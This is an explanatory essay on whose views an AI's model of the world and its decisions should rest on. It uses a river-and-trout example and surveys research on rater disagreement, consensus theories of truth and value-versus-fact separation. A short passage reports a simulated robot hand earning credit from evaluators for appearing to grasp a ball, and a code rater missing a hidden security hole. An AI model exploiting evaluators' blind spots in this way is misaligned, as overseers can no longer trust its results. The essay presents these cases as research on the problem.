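A subjective *internal model*, which someone learns by sensing and acting, differs from a *model of the world*, which describes things and their relations from no particular person's point of view. An angler's feel for where trout will rise is part of an internal model, while an encyclopedia's article on trout is part of a model of the world. A language model trained only on text has not sensed or acted in the physical world, so it is puzzling how it could have either kind of model.

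Taniguchi and colleagues propose the collective world model hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people learn internal models from experience and put parts of them into words. Over generations, language comes to reflect the structure that these models share, and a language model reconstructs that structure from text. They call the result "pseudo-objective" because it looks like an objective model of the world but comes from many subjective ones.

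In the mathematical version, person k has observations xₖ and an internal state zₖ that represents what is going on. The people share a message m, which stands for language. Leaving out people's actions, the probability of everything together is

P(m) × P(z₁ | m) × P(x₁ | z₁) × P(z₂ | m) × P(x₂ | z₂) × …

with two terms for each person. The term P(zₖ | m) says how well the person's internal state fits the shared language, and P(xₖ | zₖ) says how well that state predicts what the person observes. The theory is that language develops so as to keep a total cost low. The cost rises when people predict their observations badly, when their internal states don't fit the language, and when the language becomes too complicated.

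A simple naming game shows how people could do this without seeing into each other's heads. Two players look at the same fish. The angler has been calling it a trout, and the biologist calls it a char. The angler accepts the new name with probability

min(1, P(z | "char") / P(z | "trout"))

where z is the angler's internal impression of the fish. If that impression is half as likely for a char as for a trout, the angler accepts the name half the time. The players then swap roles. Over many rounds, the names they use come to reflect what both of them have seen. Mathematically, this is a standard way to draw samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly.

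Taniguchi and colleagues treat each sentence people write as a sample from the experience of a whole society. To predict the next word well, a language model has to form internal states of its own. Information therefore passes from people's internal states to text, and from text to the model's internal states. Taniguchi (2025) argues in *Beyond Individuals* that next-word prediction is the most effective way to learn language, because it captures the observations that language has combined.

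### What the evidence supports

The naming game has some support from experiments. Computer simulations show that it can produce shared names even when the players have different senses, and Taniguchi and colleagues cite a study of human players in which the formula predicted how often players accepted a partner's name. Other evidence comes from language models. Older ones represented words in a way that put "London" minus "UK" plus "France" close to "Paris", and later ones contain representations of places and times. The hypothesis would also explain why models trained on text and models trained on pictures come to represent some things similarly.

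This shows that text contains a lot of information about the world, but not that the information is a consensus. People who write independently about the same planet will all put Paris in France without any society-wide process of inference. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited, and that it remains open whether real conversation works like the game.

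Even if the hypothesis is right, the formula doesn't describe a fair consensus. Given everyone's internal states, the probability of a message is proportional to

P(m) × P(z₁ | m) × P(z₂ | m) × …

This multiplies people's contributions as if each person had separate evidence, so if the anglers have mostly heard the same stories, the collective model will be far too confident in those stories.

A language model also doesn't have to merge people's views to predict their writing. A farmers' newsletter about the river is likely to continue with a complaint about cormorants, and a biology paper with a discussion of water temperature. A model that averaged the two views would predict both texts badly, so training on text rewards keeping the views separate. The model may therefore learn something more like Cyc's microtheories than a consensus, except that nobody has labelled the contexts.

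When a question gives no hint of context, the view that appears in a model's answer depends on who wrote the training text, what people are able and inclined to put into words, and how developers train the model afterwards. Each of these distorts the result differently.

### Who writes

A model that learns to predict text gives more weight to people who write more. If each of the forty anglers writes ten posts about the river, each of the nine farmers writes one, and the biologist writes 200 post-length pages of reports, then the anglers contribute 400 posts' worth of text, the biologist 200, and the farmers nine.

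| | Share of people | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Anglers | 80% | 66% |
| Farmers | 18% | 1% |
| Biologist | 2% | 33% |

The farmers lose almost all their influence, and the biologist's grows more than sixteenfold. This might make the model more accurate if the biologist is right. But nobody decided that the biologist deserved a third of the influence, and a person who wrote 200 pages of nonsense would get the same share.

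Early measurements found large gaps between language models and the public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

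Those models are now old, and many of the questions concern values more than facts. But Pothugunta and Lalor's more recent comparison also found gaps, including large ones on science and technology. They had asked the models to answer as people from particular countries, so the models' default point of view doesn't fully explain the gaps.

An obvious remedy is to ask a model to answer as an angler, a farmer and the biologist in turn, then weight the answers by the number of people in each group. This would correct for how much each group writes if the model could imitate each group accurately. But a model has little text to learn from when a group writes little, and Santurkar and colleagues also found that the mismatch persisted when they prompted models to answer as members of particular groups.

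### What language can carry

The gaps would remain even if everyone wrote the same amount, because people leave out what they think their readers know. Lenat and Marcus point out that hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe. ChatGPT answered a question of that kind wrongly in 2023, though this is weak evidence about current models. People also write more about a two-headed calf than about all the calves with one head, so the frequency of a statement in text is a poor guide to how many people believe it.

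Cyc's staff wrote down the obvious for this reason, while a language model has to infer it from sentences that take it for granted, which it can often do. For example, a story in which someone holds a cat under water and then panics makes little sense unless cats breathe. Skills and sensations that people can't easily describe are harder to infer. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can fully express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Training on pictures and video helps a model learn what a cat looks like, but an angler's feel for the pull of a line may never be recorded.

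Text can also hide important differences in what people believe. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that a language model's internal states must mirror the structure of people's own because language is the only link between the two, but this seems too strong. Everyone on the river could write "Something has to change before the trout can recover" and have different changes in mind. Other sentences may reveal this, but only if the writers explain what they mean. A model can recover the differences that people express, but if they express none, several sets of beliefs will fit the text equally well.

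### What later training changes

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful, often by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. This changes whose views the model expresses. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained only on text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models also trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. One of these models gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. When a model expresses a group's most common view with near certainty, it no longer reflects how much people within that group disagree.

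In the river example, suppose that raters like answers that sound scientific, and that training multiplies the odds of the biologist's explanation by ten. Its share of the AI's answers rises from 33% to 83%. If the biologist is right, the AI now gives the correct explanation more often. But its answers reflect what the fifty people think even less accurately, and training would have shifted the answers just as far if the biologist had been wrong.

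In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether such training also narrows the range of concepts a model expresses. They used two tasks with existing human data, choosing colours for words and judging which animals or politicians are most alike. They simulated groups of people by varying the models' prompts and settings, then compared the variation within each simulated person's answers to the variation across the group.

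The comparison matters because a model can give varied answers without representing different points of view. In the human data on animals and politicians, people often disagreed with each other but rarely contradicted themselves. If a model answered at random, its answers would be consistent only half the time, so its simulated people would have no stable concepts to disagree about.

None of the models matched the conceptual diversity of real people. Models trained to suit human preferences were generally less diverse than versions trained only to follow instructions. Preference training therefore seems to reduce diversity, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the versions without it fell short too.

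Losing a few of the rarer versions of a concept does little harm to someone who wants to know what a finch is. The loss would matter more if a developer used simulated people to find out what the real people on the river believe. The simulated anglers, farmers and biologist might agree on what counts as a recovered trout population, and the AI would then have no reason to ask the real ones.

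## Whose perceptions should count?

If the AI does ask the real people on the river, someone has to decide whose answers it will use. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) splits the problem into three decisions: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum has ethical views in mind, but the same decisions arise for perceptions and beliefs. The designer has to make them in advance, because an AI can't ask people whom to consult until it has some people to ask.

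Even with one person, what an AI learns depends on how it measures that person's views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from this person's driving will speed, while one that asks how it should drive will save energy. Similarly, an angler may say that the lower pool is full of trout but never fish there. An AI that relies on the angler's words will conclude that the pool is full, while one that relies on the angler's habits will conclude that it's nearly empty.

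Leaving someone out of an average is the same as giving their answers a weight of zero, so the main question is how much each person's answers should count.

### Equals, experts and the people affected

The obvious starting point is to give all fifty people equal weight. This seems fair because everyone on the river has to live with what the AI does, and nobody has agreed to defer to anyone else's picture of the river. But a designer might also choose equal weights because they don't know who is reliable. If the biologist turns out to have forecast the last ten fish counts much better than anyone else, a designer who chose equal weights out of ignorance should drop them, while one who chose them out of fairness may want to keep them.

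Fairness seems a better reason for giving people an equal say in what the AI should aim for than in what it should believe. Letting everyone vote on why the trout are dying won't help the fish recover faster. Equal weights also favour whichever side has more people, so the anglers could gain influence by recruiting friends. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI by altering society itself, even through fertility policy or genocide.

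Weighting people by their track record would keep the recruits from having any influence until they had made good predictions. Anyone can earn weight this way, with or without a degree. Competence, as consensus theory measures it, isn't a track record because it's based on agreement with other people. But a track record needs past questions with known answers, and nobody on the river has seen what happens when irrigation stops. Short records also reward luck. If all fifty people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, one or two of them would probably get all five right.

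Where records are short, the designer could rely on recognised expertise. The biologist has temperature readings and training that the others lack, and can explain the reasoning behind a forecast. But experts disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. Although they had similar training and used the same scoring guide, their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm.

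Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists' ratings differed because of their clinical philosophies, not carelessness. These philosophies put the most weight on safety, on keeping the person engaged, or on the person's culture. Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general, but their disagreement shows that credentials don't guarantee a single expert view. The river has only one biologist, so its expert view looks more settled than it might if a second biologist blamed a parasite.

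A farmer who could lose a crop has more at stake than a biologist who lives in town. The best argument for giving extra weight to the people most affected is that mistakes hurt them, so they have a reason to watch closely and often notice what visitors miss. But having a lot to lose also tempts people to believe what suits them. A stake in the outcome is mainly a reason to count someone's values, and the expected-value formula already counts the lost crops in V, at −20 points. Giving the farmers extra weight in P as well would count their stake twice.

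Some facts are accessible only to certain people. A patient knows how much a procedure hurts better than any doctor does, and it would be absurd to average the patient's report with bystanders' guesses. Standpoint theorists, many of them feminist philosophers, extend this idea to social life. They argue that people in subordinate positions can come to see things that people above them have no need to notice. For example, a cleaner has to understand an employer's habits and moods, but the employer can get by without understanding the cleaner's. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes the related point that asking people to be impartial by forgetting their race may also mean asking them to forget what they know about racism.

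The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about that kind of person. This wrongs the speaker and deprives the hearer of knowledge. A designer could build such a prejudice into a consensus model, for instance by assuming that seasonal farm workers know nothing about the river.

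However, experiencing something doesn't always reveal its cause. Someone rejected for a job may not know how the employer treated other applicants. A researcher who sends out hundreds of matched applications may be better placed to detect discrimination. So privileged access is a better reason to give someone extra weight on particular questions than on all questions. The farmers would count most on the state of their soil, and the biologist on what warm water does to trout. Varying the weights by question rules out linear averaging, which needs the same weights for every event.

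The table applies four sets of weights to the forecasts for the river.

| Rule | Anglers' share | Farmers' share | Biologist's share | Expected value of cutting irrigation | Expected value of stocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 80% | 18% | 2% | 17.4 | 41.8 |
| The biologist counts three times, for a good record | 77% | 17% | 6% | 19.4 | 40.2 |
| The biologist gets half the weight, as the expert | 41% | 9% | 50% | 43.2 | 21.3 |
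| The farmers get half the weight, as the most affected | 49% | 50% | 1% | 10.6 | 29.4 |

Only the rule that favours the expert leads the AI to cut irrigation.

### What changes when different people judge

The best evidence on how much the choice of people matters comes from data labelling. Developers pay people to label text and pictures as safe or harmful, then use the labels to train and test AI systems. Researchers can keep the items the same and change only the people who label them. Judgments of harm depend on values as well as facts, so the results don't carry over directly to factual beliefs, such as those about trout.

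*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by more than 100 people in the United States and also labelled by in-house safety experts. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority view on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of all the conversations, and only the crowd did in the other 4%.

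*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that lets a designer choose the judges openly. A program learns to predict how each labeller in a dataset would rate any comment. The designer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The program draws many such juries, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median across juries. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments, they included 2.9 times as many non-White people and 31.5 times as many non-binary people as the original dataset implied. Their choices changed 14% of the verdicts.

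More recent studies have looked at which harms particular groups notice. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, then simulated panels of five. Among the 450 images that raised concerns about bias, panels made up entirely of Black, Latino or South Asian raters would flag 24 to 28 images, for each group, that panels of everyone else would pass. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse group caught. In the chatbot study, experts were stricter than the crowd, so expertise doesn't consistently make raters stricter or more lenient. The researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so ordinary images would probably divide people less.

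Rastogi and colleagues also asked each person how harmful they found an image and how harmful other people would find it. Demographic groups differed less on the second question. A randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater about 57% of the time when reporting their own reaction, but 53% when estimating other people's. For women compared with men, the figure fell from 55% to 52%. The smaller differences are encouraging for a model of facts, since other people's reactions are facts about the world.

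*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) looked for items that only one part of the world would consider unsafe. It sorted countries into four groups using two scales from the World Values Survey, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression. For example, one comment called the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries thought it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. About 10% of items were probably unsafe to exactly one group, and a developer would label such an item safe if they recruited no raters from that group.

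The 10% figure depends on how much certainty is required. Saakyan and colleagues started by treating every possible share of objectors in a group as equally likely, as Alice did with the bias of her coin, then updated on the ratings. Five objections from five raters give a 98% chance that most people in the group would object. But the researchers accepted groups with only three raters, where two objections give a 69% chance. That can be enough for an item to count if the other groups clearly see no problem, because the researchers required only a 50% chance that exactly one group would object. When they required 70%, the share of such items fell to about 3%.

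Including one person from each culture or ethnic group would be a poor substitute for including many people from each. On average, cultural zone accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise found that language models usually predicted people's ratings better from the individual's identity than from a demographic description. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak link between demographics and ratings in the DICES data.

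### Is the dissenter wrong, or only in the minority?

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on why the designer collected the labels. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one definition, from descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own view. An unusual label may be a mistake if the person was asked to apply a definition, but not if they were asked for their own view and gave it.

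Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried to separate mistakes from sincere differences. They used social media posts that had each been given to three labellers, who marked the post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In posts where people disagreed only about whether the content was hateful or merely offensive, 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These pairs seem to have read the same thing and set the threshold for hatred in different places. This isn't conclusive, because a careless reader would probably also highlight the obvious insult.

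A sound reason for ignoring some people's perceptions should still hold if those people were in the majority. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, which included rating suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Speed is a good reason, because rushed answers would be just as unreliable if most people had rushed. Giving every conversation the same label is a less clear reason, since someone might sincerely think every conversation was fine.

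Colour blindness passes this test easily. Suppose that 95 people in 100 couldn't tell red from green, and the other five said that ripe and unripe berries look different. The majority could hand each of the five ten berries, one at a time, and check their answers by taste. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, so even five people could prove that the difference was real. In reality, colour-blind people are the minority, including about one in twelve men of northern European descent. An AI can reasonably ignore their judgments of which berries look ripe. But their report that red and green flags look alike to them is true, and an AI that marks dangerous pools with red flags and safe ones with green needs to know it.

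Hallucinations also involve two separate claims. Someone who hears a voice when no one is speaking may believe that a person is speaking and also report hearing a voice. A recording can refute the belief, even if everyone in the room heard the same voice, but it can't refute the report, which may be the most important fact for an AI trying to help.

Delusions are harder because they often concern hidden plots, which no recording can rule out. Baum cites the philosopher Michel Foucault on how much ideas of madness have changed over time, and warns that current ideas aren't necessarily correct. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, the wife of Richard Nixon's campaign director, told reporters about illegal activity around the president, and Nixon's aides dismissed her as unstable. Much of what she said was true, and psychologists now use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases where a clinician mistakes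 an accurate report for a delusion. A diagnosis is therefore a reason to check someone's claims more carefully, but not to give all their beliefs zero weight.

Baum estimates that about a quarter of people alive are under 15, and elections exclude them because they supposedly lack the capacity to judge. A four-year-old who thinks the moon follows the family car is mistaken, and would still be mistaken if most people were four. But a child who swims in the river every day may know better than any adult which pools have turned warm. Researchers seldom find out what children perceive. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how safe people find AI-generated images, had no children among its raters.

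*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Suppose the grandparent believes that it's 1975 and that a long-dead spouse is waiting at the station. The robot shouldn't adopt these beliefs, but it should record that the grandparent holds them, because they may lead the grandparent to walk out of the house in the middle of the night.

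People who are absent from the data were never asked, so they can't be counted as mistaken or outvoted. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. A developer who can't recruit the missing people might ask a language model to rate items as they would. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four small models, and on the dataset that covered all four cultural groups, none consistently beat a program that called every item unsafe. Larger models may do better, but AI raters also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of AI raters gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in a safety dataset, so the developer would still have to choose whose judgment to use.

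Baum argues that an AI could do future people enormous harm if it ignored their interests. Because they can't answer questions, someone alive now would have to speak for them. Using a proxy this way makes sense for values, but it adds nothing to a model of facts. Someone who thinks the irrigation cut has a 0.9 chance of working should also think there is a 0.9 chance that well-informed people in the future will know it worked. A proxy's estimate of what future people will believe is therefore the proxy's own forecast, and counting it for millions of them would give one person millions of votes. The AI can serve future people better by keeping records that will let them correct its model.

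### Who decides who decides?

Someone has to choose which rule to use. The people on the river could vote on it, but someone would first have to decide who could take part. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. Baum describes it as "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", and points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

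A common answer is to include everyone whom the decision affects. For a model of facts, this is circular, because the designer would need a model of the river to choose the people who will supply the model. If the biologist is right, cutting irrigation will also save the trout in a village downstream, so the villagers should take part. If the farmers are right, cormorants will eat those trout whatever the AI does, so the decision won't affect the villagers. The designer could instead include anyone whom the decision would affect under any seriously proposed model. That would work for a river, but for an AI with worldwide effects it would include nearly everyone.

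Another answer is to start with an existing group and let its members correct its boundaries, which is how most electorates grew. But a group can keep approving its own boundaries indefinitely, as all-male electorates did for generations, so its approval is weak evidence that the boundaries are fair. Outsiders would need some way to challenge their exclusion. The designer could instead include everyone by default and require a reason for excluding anyone, such as one that would still apply if those people were in the majority. Somebody would still have to judge the reasons, but the people excluded could read them.

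The most practical approach is to find out whether the boundary affects the decision at all. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. The same calculation is simple for the river. The biologist's model favours cutting irrigation by 70 points, each angler's favours stocking by 30, and each farmer's favours stocking by 10. If the anglers and farmers count once each and the biologist counts *w* times, the AI should cut irrigation when

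70*w* > (40 × 30) + (9 × 10) = 1,290

which means that the biologist would have to count for more than 18 people. The group doesn't need to agree on an exact weight. Someone who thinks the biologist should count twice and someone who thinks ten times would both have the AI stock the river. The regress remains a serious problem only if some people would put the weight above 18 and others below it.

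### A consensus that nobody reached

An AI can also hide these choices by presenting a consensus that doesn't exist, which Neuman calls "alignment-induced consensus". Developers train models to acknowledge every perspective, avoid offence and recommend compromise, and the resulting moderate answer can conceal that several groups hold incompatible views. Neuman adds that a developer who tries to correct this by including neglected groups must still decide whether to weight them by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and that no choice is neutral.

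Averaging can have the same effect without any special training. Suppose one psychiatrist rates a reply about suicide 1 out of 5 because it doesn't direct the person to emergency help, and another rates it 5 because it keeps the person talking. The average of 3 matches neither view, and a model that learned to write replies both would rate 3 might satisfy neither psychiatrist.

A model that learns from majority votes may also be too confident. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on the majority's labels and another to predict each labeller's label separately. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, the first model's average confidence when it was wrong was 71%, compared with 50% for the second. The second model's confidence better reflected disagreement among labellers, but it was slightly worse at matching the majority on disputed posts.

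The simplest safeguard is to report the disagreement along with the result. In the river example, the plain average doesn't show that one forecast is far above the rest. If the AI also listed everyone's answers, the anglers would see how far the biologist's forecast was from their own and could ask to look at the temperature records.

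## Should an AI follow human consensus or the evidence?

If the anglers still disagree after seeing the temperature records, the AI would have to choose between what most people on the river believe and the evidence in the records. One reason to prefer the evidence is that a consensus can be wrong. In 1980 nearly all doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium caused most ulcers. An AI that followed the 1980 consensus would have told patients to relax, although most of them needed antibiotics.

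A consensus theory of truth holds that a statement is true because people generally agree on it. The theory implies that stress caused ulcers until enough doctors changed their minds, even though nothing in anyone's stomach had changed. It is false by its own standard, because people don't generally agree on it. It would also let a government make a statement true by forcing everyone to accept it. Hardly any philosophers defend the theory in this simple form.

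The versions that philosophers do defend concern an agreement that people haven't reached yet. In 1878 Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates a question is bound to share in the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later clarified that people never have to reach this agreement, and that he meant the belief that would hold up however long they kept investigating.

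Jürgen Habermas put conditions on the discussion instead. According to *Habermas’ consensus theory of truth*, he held that a sentence is true if and only if people can uphold it in a rational discussion where everyone has an equal chance to take part and to offer interpretations and justifications. But fifty people could hold a perfectly fair discussion and still uphold the wrong explanation for the dead trout because none of them had a thermometer. Habermas later adopted a position closer to realism, which Italia examines in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Habermas’ Pragmatic Realism*.

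Neither version gives the AI a consensus it can use by July. Peirce's investigators eventually agree because the evidence forces them to, so an AI trying to predict their agreement would have to look at the evidence anyway. John Dewey's version is more practical. He called a claim true only once inquiry had tested it, and came to prefer the phrase "warranted assertibility". An AI that can't wait for inquiry to end can still act on the explanation that has survived the most testing.

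### Which facts depend on people?

Ulcers are an easy case because whether bacteria cause them doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But an AI that ignored consensus would be wrong about facts that do depend on what people think.

| Claim | What makes it true | What agreement can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round | The shape of the Earth | Provide evidence |
| This note is money, or the border runs along this river | Rules that a community accepts | Create the rules |
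| This berry is red, this hurts, or that joke is offensive | How people perceive it | Describe typical reactions |
| This condition is a disease | Facts about the body and, on most accounts, a judgment of harm | Settle the judgment but not the facts |

The philosopher John Searle explained money and borders with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as money in a country where people accept the central bank's notes as money. The farmers' water rights exist in the same way. An AI that dismissed these rights because no instrument can detect them would be wrong about who may use the river's water.

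But people who accept a rule can still be wrong about how it applies. A forged note is a forgery even if all fifty people who handle it think it's real, because the rule they accept is about where notes come from. A recession can also begin before anyone believes it has. So even with money, an AI should look to consensus for the rules and to evidence for how they apply and what effects they have.

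Colour, pain and offence all depend on people, but they depend on agreement to different degrees. A berry is arguably red because it looks red to most people in ordinary light, so agreement matters a lot. Pain doesn't depend on agreement, because a patient in pain would still be in pain if everyone else denied it. Offence is somewhere between the two. Whether a joke offends farmers is a fact about farmers, so the AI has to ask them and not anglers, and the most accurate answer may be that it offends a third of them.

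The word "disease" mixes facts with evaluation. The philosopher Christopher Boorse argued that a disease is simply a departure from normal biological function. Jerome Wakefield replied that, to count as a mental disorder, the departure must also be harmful by a society's standards. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in 1973, and its members upheld the decision in a vote in 1974. Voting makes more sense as a way to decide what counts as harm than as a way to find out what causes ulcers, although most of the people this decision concerned had no vote.

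Calling a river's trout population "recovered", like calling a condition a "disease", is partly a value judgment. The AI could use survey evidence for the number of trout breeding in the river and defer to people on how many are enough and whether hatchery fish should count, since no survey can settle those questions.

### Goals from the public, predictions from experts

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) base a method on this division of labour. They imagine a member of the public rating an AI's answers to someone in a medical emergency. The rater wants the person to survive, so prefers the answers that seem most likely to help. If the rater is wrong about medicine, those ratings will teach the AI to give harmful advice, even though the rater's goal was good. The researchers call this mixing of goals and predictions "normative-empirical conflation".

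Their remedy is to ask the public only about objectives. A group H's support for an action *a* is then approximately

φ(H, *a*) ≈ Σ φ(H, *j*) × Δp\*(*j* | *a*)

where the sum runs over the objectives *j*. The term φ(H, *j*) is how much the group wants an objective, which comes from the public. The term Δp\*(*j* | *a*) is how much the action changes the chance of achieving it, which comes from the best available model of the world.

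On the river, the objectives are a recovered fish population (100 points), avoiding crop losses (20) and avoiding the cost of stocking (10). Suppose the biologist's model is the best available and the fish won't recover unless the AI does something. Cutting irrigation then scores 100 × 0.9 − 20 = 70, and stocking scores 100 × 0.1 − 10 = 0. If the AI asked all fifty people to score both actions using their own forecasts, the averages would be 17.4 for cutting irrigation and 41.8 for stocking. The formula changes the decision from stocking to cutting irrigation without changing anybody's values, but only because it gives one person's forecasts all the weight.

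Konya and colleagues tested the method on how a chatbot should answer mental health questions, from general enquiries to emergencies. About 300 Americans suggested good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 turned the suggestions with broad support into draft objectives, seven mental health experts refined the wording, and about 300 more Americans voted. Between 96% and 98% supported the final sets of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every group the researchers checked, including political parties, ages and religions.

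An earlier project used a similar process to write a policy for chatbot behavior, which 76% of the public supported. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies because judging a policy also requires predicting its effects. That is plausible, but objectives are also vaguer. Few people would vote against "The user avoids impulsive actions", and those who vote for it may have different actions in mind.

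The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each type of question. One rule was never to tell users that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms. The experts also judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. GPT-4o then scored chatbot answers by how well they followed the rules, giving more weight to the rules that the experts thought would help most. For 65 answers, these scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' direct judgments of how well the answers served the objectives.

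This shows that a set of written rules can reproduce expert opinion, but not that the experts' predictions were right, because nobody measured what happened to users. A less prominent result does support separating goals from predictions. Experts' stated support for a rule correlated slightly negatively (−0.17) with how useful the rule turned out to be for scoring answers, while their judgments of the rule's effect on each objective correlated slightly positively (0.23). With only 65 answers, chance could account for the difference.

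The separation also wasn't complete. One of the bad outcomes on the ballot was that a user "develops a clinically inaccurate perception of mental health", so even if the public voted for accuracy, the experts still had to decide what was accurate.

### Learning from people who are mistaken

An AI could also keep asking people to rate its actions, and correct for their mistaken beliefs when it interprets the ratings. Lang and Forré begin with a real case in which an AI was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes gave it credit for grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the AI had known what the evaluators thought they saw, it could have concluded that they valued grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

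They develop the idea with an evaluator who rates computer code. In this simplified version, the scores are invented:

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code with a hidden security hole | Working code | 4 |
| B | Working code with an obvious security hole | Working code with a security hole | −6 |

An AI that compared the scores only with the programs' contents would find two programs with the same features but scores ten points apart. It might treat the evaluator as erratic and average the two scores. The scores make sense if the AI also takes into account what the evaluator believed. Working code adds 4 points and a security hole subtracts 10, so the AI should value program A at −6, the score the evaluator would have given after spotting the hole.

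The AI never has to adopt the evaluator's belief that program A is safe, but it does need program B, because without it the scores contain no information about whether the evaluator likes or dislikes security holes. Lang and Forré prove more generally that an AI that knows how the evaluator forms beliefs can work out the evaluator's values, as long as those beliefs vary enough across the examples. In practice, the evaluator must recognise every important kind of problem at least some of the time.

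An angler might praise the AI because the river's lower pool is full of trout, without realising that they all came from the hatchery. If the angler wants wild fish, the AI should count the praise as support for wild fish, not for stocking.

The difficult part is finding out what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model as a stand-in for the evaluator. Developers could prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might share the evaluator's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper is purely theoretical. The AI's own model also has to be right about what the evaluator missed. As an example of how capable it might need to be, they mention judging whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which was still an open problem in 2025.

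Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea of extrapolated volition goes much further, by having an AI do what people would want "if we knew more" and were improved in other ways. Correcting a belief about one security hole is a small step in that direction, but correcting all of a person's beliefs at once is much riskier. People who learned that much might also come to want different things, and nobody could ask these hypothetical people whether the AI had guessed correctly.

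### Treating what people say as evidence

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would apply a similar distinction to everything people write. They propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appearing in the training data. The system would record as an observation only that someone wrote the sentence. It would treat the sentence's truth as a latent variable, one possible cause of the writing among others, such as the author's motives.

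Suppose all forty anglers say that the river has too few breeding adults. The AI initially assigns this claim a probability of 50%, and estimates that each angler would make it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. If the anglers had formed their opinions independently, their agreement would make the claim almost certain. But even if the claim were true, forty independent anglers this unreliable would all say so only about once in 750 million times.

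It's far more likely that the anglers are all repeating one story. If so, their forty statements are no stronger evidence than one, and the AI should give the claim a probability of 60%. An AI that explains a consensus this way can treat it as strong or weak evidence depending on how people came to agree, whereas an averaging rule gives forty anglers the same weight regardless.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the design in more detail. The system treats sentences that can't be true or false, such as "Hello!", as records that someone said them. It does the same with sentences that look factual but express a preference, such as "Red is the best color". It treats published scientific theories as hypotheses and weights each one by how well it fits direct observations, so it isn't bound by the current scientific consensus.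 With the right biopsies in its data, such a system might have given significant weight to the bacterial theory of ulcers before most doctors took it seriously.

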